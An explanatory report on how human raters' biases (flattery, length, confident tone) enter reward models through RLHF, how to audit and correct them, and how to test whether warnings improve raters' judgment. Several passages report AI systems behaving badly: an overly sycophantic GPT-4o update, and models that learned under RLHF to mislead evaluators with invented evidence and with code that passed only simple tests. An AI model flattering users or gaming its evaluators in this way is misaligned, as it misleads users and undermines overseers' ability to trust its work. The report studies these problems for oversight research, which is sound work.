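# Does warning human raters about their biases improve AI oversight?

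## How human judgments shape AI systems, and how a shared bias gets in

AI companies pay human raters to compare or score the outputs of AI systems. Developers use these ratings to train models to produce more of what raters liked, and to check how well a finished model behaves. Both uses assume that a high rating marks a good answer, but raters tend to favour answers that flatter, agree, run long or sound confident, so their ratings partly reflect something other than quality. The easiest remedy is to warn raters about these biases before they start. Whether that helps depends partly on psychology and partly on how developers use many individual ratings to shape a model's behaviour.

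### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

Human judgments shape AI systems mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. The standard procedure for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps.

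1. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, predicting which output people would prefer.
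3. The language model then answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started.

The third step used no new labels from contractors. The reward model scored the answers instead, so any pattern it had learned from the contractors' earlier choices, sound or not, applied to every answer.

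RLHF is now only one component of post-training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, according to *The RLHF Book*, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert. Preference data matter most for style and for qualities that are hard to write down. The book's chapter *Preference Data* explains that many teams new to RLHF now use AI judgments instead of human ones because human data are so expensive.

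### Raters, overseers and ordinary users

A rater, also called a "labeller" or "annotator", is a person paid to compare or score AI outputs, usually by following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters with a screening test, trained them on the project, wrote detailed guidance for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the raters had to infer what a stranger wanted.

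An overseer checks an AI system's work while the system is in use and can accept, correct or reject it, as a radiologist does when correcting an AI-written report on a patient. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong, and they distinguish the overseer from the person who uses the system to get a task done. They also warn that overseers miss errors and sometimes introduce new ones. These mistakes usually harm only the case at hand, whereas a rater's habits can affect every later user through training.

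Many experiments study neither group. They recruit ordinary users, who, unlike raters, are the ones being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, but a paid rater reading the same exchange may not like the validation as much.

Users' reactions sometimes enter training directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became overly supportive, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

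In some rating programmes, the rater is also the user. They hold a conversation with the model and pick the better of two replies, so they are judging answers to their own words. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, because a rater who believes a mistake in the prompt will favour the reply that agrees with it. They did not test the conjecture. Separating the two roles is harder in long conversations because, as Lambert points out, someone has to choose a reply before the next turn can begin.

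### The choice model, with an example

Most reward models rest on a simple account of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B, and the formula is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that best explain the observed choices.

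Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that has a serious flaw. A plain answer names the flaw, while a flattering one praises the plan and mentions the flaw only vaguely. The plain answer is better by 0.5 on quality alone, but the praise makes the flattering answer seem better to the rater than it is.

| Boost from flattery | Flattering answer's lead | Share of choices it wins |
|---|---|---|
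| None | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 57% |
| 0.6, after a warning | +0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 48% |

With a boost of 0.8, a reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the flattering answer 0.3 higher than the plain one. Each label records only which answer the rater chose, not why, so the model combines the 0.5 for quality and the 0.8 for flattery into a single difference in score.

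The warning in the third row removed a quarter of the bias, but the flattering answer still scores higher. The better answer wins only when the boost falls below 0.5, so an experiment can find that warning raters has a real effect on a pair like this one even though the reward model still ranks the same answer first.

Actual preference data contain pairs with many different quality gaps. The warning in the example cuts flattery's boost from 0.8 to 0.6, so it reverses the result only for pairs whose gap lies between those values. A flattering answer that is worse by 2 loses even without the warning, and one that is worse by 0.1 wins even with it. A warning can also overcorrect by pushing the boost below zero, so that raters start marking down correct answers for being polite.

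### Why more raters do not help

Even the unbiased raters in the first row choose the worse answer 38% of the time, because people misread, get tired, or weigh things differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls such variation random error because it doesn't push labels in a consistent direction, and distinguishes it from systematic error, which distorts labels predictably.

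When raters vote, adding more of them reduces the effect of independent errors, but if a shared bias leads most raters to the wrong answer, it makes that answer more likely to win. If 101 independent raters have no bias and each wrongly picks the flattering answer 38% of the time, the majority picks it less than 1% of the time. If all of them have the flattery boost of 0.8, each picks the flattering answer 57% of the time and the majority picks it about 93% of the time.

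For the same reason, agreement between raters does little to reveal a shared bias. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task. In the example, a flattery boost of 2 would lead raters to choose the worse answer 82% of the time, and any two of them would agree about 70% of the time. High agreement can therefore come from a strong shared bias as well as from careful rating.

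A bias can shift overall preferences even if only some raters have it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which 20% of labels come from raters whose chance of preferring a certain kind of answer has risen by 15 percentage points. Overall preference then shifts by 20% of 15, or 3 points, so a pair that would have split evenly goes 53 to 47. Adding raters doesn't reduce this shift if the biased share of labels stays the same. The paper presents a hypothesis about raters under stress and uses invented figures, but the arithmetic applies to any shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions are not fully independent. Nobody has measured the real correlation between such raters, but if it were 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters would provide about as much information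 as 48 independent people.

A simulation also suggests that systematic bias in human ratings does more damage than random noise. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained models to predict human ratings from several automated judges' scores, then corrupted the ratings. The system still explained over half the variation when 30% of the ratings carried random noise, but less than 40% when half the ratings were consistently shifted up or down. Because the two figures come from different amounts of corruption, they don't show how much worse systematic bias is.

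### What training does with a small lead

In the third step, optimisation can enlarge the reward model's preference. In an idealised version of this step, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/s), where d is the difference in their rewards and s is the strength of the drift penalty. With an illustrative penalty strength of 0.1, the unwarned raters' lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 20, while the warned raters' lead of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7. If the boost falls to 0.4, the lead becomes −0.1 and training divides the odds by 2.7. A partial reduction in the boost is therefore useful because it slows the drift, but the sign of the lead determines the drift's direction.

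Shapira and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Under light optimisation, agreement with false beliefs rises when the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse this effect. To measure how often public reward models have this bias, they took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. RLHF can therefore also reduce sycophancy where the reward model scores corrections higher.

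### Sycophancy and other hard cases

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes how the word's use in AI has shifted somewhat since a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, who worried about systems that please people in the short term whatever the consequences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives the now popular definition, which is favoring responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Later work on "social" sycophancy also covers flattery and validation when no factual claim is involved.

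In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as a problem only when it is inappropriate, meaning that an answer offers validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. This definition makes the problem smaller, because they find that raters' preference for validating answers is weak on average and concentrated in contexts where agreement is often right.

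It also explains why these biases are hard to remove. An examiner who worries about favouritism can cover the candidate's name and mark the same script. A rater cannot hide flattery in this way, because it is part of the text being judged. Removing the warm phrases changes the answer and might make it worse, since tact can be part of quality. Confidence presents a similar problem, because it deserves credit when the writer is right, and the rater may be unable to tell.

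Sharma and colleagues tested that last situation. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, paired a correct, explanatory answer with a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. To make the wrong answers convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crud-workers judged each pair without internet access. The workers tended to prefer the correct answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time.

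These workers were facing a good argument for something false on a subject they did not know well. They did not already hold the beliefs in question, so the argument was not flattering them, and a warning about sycophancy alone seems unlikely to have supplied the knowledge they lacked. The difficulty probably grows as models become more capable. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to become harder as the gap between a system's abilities and its overseer's widens, so they plan to use AI assistance.

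### Five kinds of remedy

In the business-plan example there are two ways to make the better answer win. One is to shrink the boost from flattery. The other is to make the quality gap more visible: if raters saw the plain answer as better by 1 instead of 0.5, flattery worth 0.8 would lose without anyone having weakened it. A warning aims mainly at the boost. The alternatives can act on either number, and someone running a rating programme has five broad choices:

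- Warn raters that a bias exists or may affect them, with no practice and no change to the task.
- Train them to recognise a bias and counter it, using exercises and feedback.
- Give them a standard, in the form of guidelines and scored examples that settle, for instance, whether correctness comes before tone.
- Pay for accuracy, or make raters explain their choices, in the hope that they will look harder.
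- Change the task itself: what raters see, what they can look up, and whether they must reach a view of their own before reading the AI system's answer.

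## Finding out which biases affect raters, and how strongly

Anyone running a rating programme needs to know which biases its raters have before choosing among these remedies. If flattery doesn't sway raters, warning them about it is pointless and may make them overcorrect. The evidence varies a good deal between biases, and some biases found in reward models are weak or absent in people who judge the same answers.

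### How to run an audit

The cheapest audit looks at existing ratings and counts how often the chosen answer was the longer, warmer or more confident of the two. Its weakness is that features occur together. Long answers often contain more information, so raters who choose them may simply want the information. A controlled audit avoids this problem by changing one feature and keeping the content fixed:

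1. Draw a sample of prompts from the programme, with one answer to each.
2. Rewrite each answer to add the suspect feature, for instance by praising the user's question, without changing any of its claims.
3. Rewrite the result again to take the feature out.
4. Show raters the versions from steps 2 and 3 side by side in random order, without telling them what differs, and allow ties.
5. Count how often they prefer the version with the feature.

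Step 3 is useful even though the original answer already lacks the feature, because a language model usually does the rewriting and may also tidy the grammar or drop a detail. Comparing two rewritten versions makes these side effects roughly equal on both sides. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this kind of double rewriting to compare people with reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

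If the feature makes no difference to raters, they will prefer each version about half the time. A share p corresponds to a boost of ln(p / (1 − p)) on the choice model's scale, so a share of 56% means a boost of 0.24, and a share of 69% means a boost of 0.8, as in the business-plan example. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the audit would probably detect the larger boost but could easily miss the smaller one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 56%, the audit needs about 540 pairs.

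An audit of whether answers agree with users also has to record whether the user was right, since only inappropriate agreement is a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each user's claim (for example, as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify) before deciding whether an answer agreed too readily.

### Agreement and flattery

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues audited existing ratings using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression to predict the workers' choices from all the features together, which estimates each feature's effect with the others held constant. The regression predicted 71.3% of the held-out choices correctly, about the same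 as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters chose, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a boost of about 0.24. A bias of that size can make the worse answer win more often only if the better answer would otherwise win less than 56% of the time.

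In 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined HH-RLHF again, along with two other datasets. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table compares the chosen answer with the rejected one.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
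| Chatbot Arena | Users judging answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These are existing ratings, so other features of the answers may explain part of the difference.

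The results differ when split by whether the user was right. The margin here is the last percentage in each row minus the first, so a positive number means raters leaned towards agreement. In HH-RLHF, the margin was 14.5 points on valid factual claims but only 3.4 points on invalid moral ones. In Community Alignment, the margin on invalid moral claims was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena was the exception, with a margin of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims. Its voters also leaned further towards agreement when the stakes were high, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers leaned less.

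Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three datasets may have put people into different roles. Someone voting in Chatbot Arena is often choosing the answer they would like to receive. Cheng and colleagues studied people in that position in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated the replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

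Paid raters usually have no such stake, so the result matters most to companies that use customers' reactions as ratings, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI says that its automated evaluations looked good before the release, and that the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically name sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release evaluations tracked it. The company followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

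The testers had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the users' ratings, but OpenAI had only their impression to weigh against those measurements. An audit of agreement would have let OpenAI measure the problem too.

### Confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions that changed the tone. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the answers, and another marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

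Telling a model to sound confident can change what it claims as well as how it sounds. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves to estimate how many errors the answers in each tone actually contained.

| Tone requested | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
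| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most factual errors in the authoritative answers, but crowdworkers marked the fewest there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 answers were spread over five instructions, so each percentage is based on about 60 answers at most. But small samples alone can't easily explain why the crowdworkers' counts run in the opposite direction to the researchers'.

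The models date from 2023, so their factual error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The finding about people is more likely to still hold, since it concerns how much they check when a text sounds confident. These workers would not have learned from a warning which claims were false, and they already had instructions to look facts up.

Factual errors also had little effect on the overall scores. In a separate set of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score that other workers gave. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. So a single score can hide the errors that matter most, even when some raters would have noticed them.

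The same study reports a "priming effect". The workers who had checked each answer for a list of errors also gave it an overall score. For almost every type of error, their scores followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had rated only quality. Asking raters to look for particular flaws seems to change what their overall rating reflects, which is one reason to think labelling guidelines could help.

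Part of the effect may arise because the same person supplied both the error marks and the overall score, so a poor first impression could have affected both. Another result supports this explanation. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although its facts were no less accurate. An auditor who wants a measure of quality that isn't influenced by questions about specific errors should therefore collect overall scores from people who haven't been asked those questions.

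### What the reward model adds

Raters' biases reach a finished model only through the reward model, which may weaken, copy or amplify them. The preference for longer answers is the clearest example of amplification. Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied it in three datasets in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), but only one of these, WebGPT, has labels from human annotators. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons of long answers to questions, and the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, a mild preference that may be partly justified.

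A reward model trained on those comparisons depended much more on length. Within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues trained a language model against these scores, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer answers.

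To see why, they tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each pair as it trained. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, which suggests it had learned little about why raters chose as they did. Where it was confident, it usually ranked the longer answer first, including in most cases where it was confidently wrong. Length is an easy pattern to learn, so it can dominate the scores even when it explains only a small part of raters' choices.

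Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people and models on the same altered answers. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. Each pair received three judgments, and the majority decided. The sycophancy prompts had to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For every feature except vagueness, the raters came from the recruitment site Prolific, had passed its assessment for AI work, and had to justify each choice in writing. The vagueness prompts were about language-processing research, so three of the researchers judged those pairs.

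They then gave the pairs to four open reward models, all trained on a collection of preference data called Skywork, and to three commercial language models acting as judges. People and reward models differed most on padding, jargon and vagueness:

- **Length.** People preferred the padded version 33.7% of the time, and reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time.
- **Jargon.** People preferred the version with more technical language 20.9% of the time, against 47.5% for reward models.
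- **Vagueness.** Reward models favoured the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the researchers did.
- **Lists.** Reward models favoured the list 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often.
- **Sycophancy.** People split roughly evenly. Reward models favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but the language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

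These raters already disliked padding and jargon, so a warning against either would have targeted a bias they did not have. Their preference for lists is a more plausible target, but the experiment cannot show whether it was a mistake. A list with the same content may be easier to read, and readers may reasonably want that.

The even split on sycophancy does not rule out a bias as small as the one Sharma and colleagues found, because with at most 100 pairs the margin of error is easily that large. The flattery was also mild, since the model that rewrote the answers was told not to go over the top. The raters were reading answers to somebody else's opinions, and having to write a justification may have made them more careful than raters who only click.

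The jargon result also shows how an audit of existing ratings can mislead. People clearly disliked jargon when little else differed between the answers. Yet in a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon probably comes with other things that raters value, such as expertise. A reward model trained only on the choices can learn to reward the jargon itself.

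This comparison cannot exactly separate the raters' share of the bias from the model's. The people on Prolific were not the people who had labelled Skywork, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups. A company can avoid this problem by giving the same altered pairs to its own raters and to the reward model trained on their choices. If only the reward model shows a bias, there is little point in warning the raters about it.

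The figures for sycophancy suggest that replacing human raters with AI judges can introduce a new bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found one way this might happen. They asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

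They then trained a small model on scores from a judge using such criteria. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to produce a gap. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

### Mistakes that get past raters after training

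An audit measures how raters respond to current answers, but training then changes those answers and favours flaws that raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people to check a model's work from before and after RLHF.

In a reading task, 35 freelancers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's answer with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

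RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the setup. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other. In programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained reading model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed others.

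The setup limits how far these results generalize. Even before RLHF, people got the reading questions wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. With three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, many of them must have relied on the model's argument. In programming, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, not through human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because their evaluators tended to write simple ones. This reward matched the evaluators' judgments nearly as well as the evaluators matched one another, but a developer with a fuller set of tests would presumably use it. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

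The experiments therefore show what can happen when the reward covers only what hurried people check, but they do not show that RLHF generally has this effect. They are still a reason for a rating programme to repeat the audit after each round of training and to include answers known to be wrong. An audit that varied only tone and length would have missed the programming model's errors, because the errors were in cases that nobody tested.

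### Correcting ratings after collection

Developers can reduce some biases without involving raters, by changing the data or how the reward model learns from it. The methods differ mainly in how much they require developers to know about the bias beforehand.

Balancing the data requires only a feature that a program can measure. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer answers won as often as they lost at each difference in length. This worked well on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange votes, where the trained model wrote shorter answers that a simulated panel of judges preferred. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model then predicted human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. On the third dataset, whose labels were generated automatically, the correlation hardly fell.

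They also tried a method that does not require identifying a bias. It adds training pairs in which an answer to the right prompt, even one that raters had rejected, is labeled better than an answer to some other prompt. Length does not predict which answer is better in these pairs, so the reward model has to rely on relevance. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. Answers still grew during training, but to 139 tokens instead of 230.

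Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on counterfactual examples aimed at one bias at a time. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the bias and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer should still be preferred, because it was already better and the rewrite added only padding or jargon to the other. Training on 500 to 1,000 such examples per bias, mixed with some ordinary comparisons for the list and jargon biases, reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' scores on a general reward-model test barely changed.

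Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Both changes are within the margin of error, but they fit the earlier findings. The reward models had not favored flattery or lists more than people did, so training against those features pushed them too far the other way. The method requires the developer to know which feature is a problem and that the reward model currently overvalues it. Its measure of success was agreement with people, so it could not reveal a bias that people and the reward model share.

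Developers can also give a reward model something close to a warning. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. When they used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, it picked less sycophantic ones with this exchange than without it. To use this method, developers only need to be able to describe the bias in words. Later experiments test what happens when people receive such a description.

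Another approach keeps every choice but gives less weight to those that look biased. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), each choice gets its own reliability, β, which multiplies the score difference a − b in the choice model. When β is close to zero, the choice model predicts a near coin toss whatever the scores are, so the choice says little about which answer is better. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula turns this into a weight:

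β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With illustrative values of θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Suppose three out of four raters choose the biased answer. Ordinary training scores that answer higher, but the order reverses if each biased choice has less than a third of the weight of an unbiased one. Weights of 0.05 and 0.95 easily meet that condition. This weighting can therefore reverse the result even when a clear majority chooses the biased answer, which a modest reduction in the raters' own bias cannot do.

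Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 known reasoning errors, such as anchoring (staying too close to the first figure or idea one meets). They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on the raters' choices lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the weights raised it to 67.6%.

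The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. The weights improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of error that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but made almost no difference for the four that it identified less than 55% of the time. The researchers also needed about 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse cases where the judge was consistently wrong, and more labelled data to set k and θ.

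Nobody in the study rated anything, and the questions had known right answers. A bias toward flattery would be harder to detect. A judge that flags every choice of an agreeable answer would also discount raters who chose it because the user was right. To avoid this, the judge would have to determine whether the user was right, which the raters themselves often could not do on difficult subjects.

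## Testing whether an intervention improves judgment

If raters favour flattering answers, a warning may make them choose such answers less often without improving their judgment. Raters who chose at random would show no preference for flattery. Raters who rejected every flattering answer would never approve a flattering mistake, but they would also reject every flattering answer that was correct. A useful test therefore has to measure how raters treat both good and bad answers.

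### Discrimination and leniency

Discrimination is how well a rater tells good answers from bad ones. Leniency is how readily a rater accepts answers in general, good or bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, measures the two separately. It needs only two numbers from a rater who accepts or rejects answers one at a time: H, the share of correct answers accepted, and F, the share of wrong answers accepted. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

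d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of being correct, and that the rater accepts the answer if that impression passes a threshold. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong ones are convincing too. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a rater who is guessing. c is the position of the threshold, which is negative for a lenient rater, positive for a strict one and 0 for a neutral one.

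A rater who only becomes stricter accepts fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. To accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones, the rater has to get better at telling them apart.

### A warning that seems to work

Imagine raters who accept 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. After a warning about flattery, they accept 75% and 35%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
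| Correct answers accepted (H) | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 50% | 35% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.64 | −0.14 |
| Accuracy if half the answers are correct | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if three quarters are correct | 80% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy if one quarter are correct | 60% | 67.5% |

After the warning, the raters accept fewer wrong answers, but they have become worse at telling right from wrong. If they had only become stricter, with d′ still at 1.28, they would have accepted about 81% of correct answers when they accepted 35% of wrong ones, but they accept 75%. Counting only the wrong answers they accept would therefore make the warning look like a success.

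Accuracy on a balanced set does not show the change, because the 15 points gained on wrong answers cancel the 15 points lost on correct ones. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain accuracy mixes discrimination with leniency, and so does the difference H − F, which is 40 points before and after. Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers, so the same warning lowers it when the model is usually right and raises it when the model is usually wrong. Test reports should therefore give H and F separately, so that readers can calculate the accuracy for their own mix.

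Strictness can be worthwhile. An overseer checking AI-written medical reports may gladly reject some good ones to stop a dangerous error. Strictness is harder to justify in RLHF, because if raters reject correct answers for being polite, the reward model will learn to penalize politeness.

### When people become suspicious of everything

Instructions can easily change how lenient raters are without improving their judgment. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a 1976 analysis of jury decisions in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

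Researchers who study misinformation have argued over the same distinction. Two online games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, show players common techniques for misleading people. In early studies, researchers mostly compared players' average ratings of news items and concluded that the games worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies and found that players had become more likely to call any item false. When the true and fake items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

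A larger reanalysis reached the opposite conclusion about games. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Because it covers so many experiments, it is the better guide to the average effect. But games and videos give people examples or practice, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of a bare warning.

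Puppart and Aru (2025) found overcorrection when students used AI answers. High-school seniors solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. Students followed wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this, but it made them ignore more of the correct ones. An experiment with only wrong recommendations would have found no significant benefit from the text and missed the harm.

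Many studies of AI advice would have missed such an effect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 measured overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, while only eight specifically measured rejection of correct advice. The suspicion can become so general that one participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, took agreement itself as a reason for doubt and said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude".

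AI judges need the same scrutiny. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested language models on true and false claims and found that most interventions changed the models' leniency more than their ability to tell the two apart. One exception was a bare warning, which improved that ability in one of the three models.

### Rating errors and rating accuracy

Psychologists who study job appraisals faced this problem long before people began rating chatbots. They had looked for faults in the pattern of a rater's scores, which can be done without knowing the correct scores. These faults included leniency, halo (letting a general impression affect the scores for separate qualities) and range restriction (using only a narrow part of the scale).

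In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) combined 10 studies, with a total sample of 1,096, to test whether such measures indicate accuracy. The average correlation between error and accuracy was .05, so one explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in the other. Even at the 90th percentile, after statistical corrections, the correlation was only .11. Murphy and Balzer found no conditions that changed the relationship and advised against using error measures as a substitute for accuracy.

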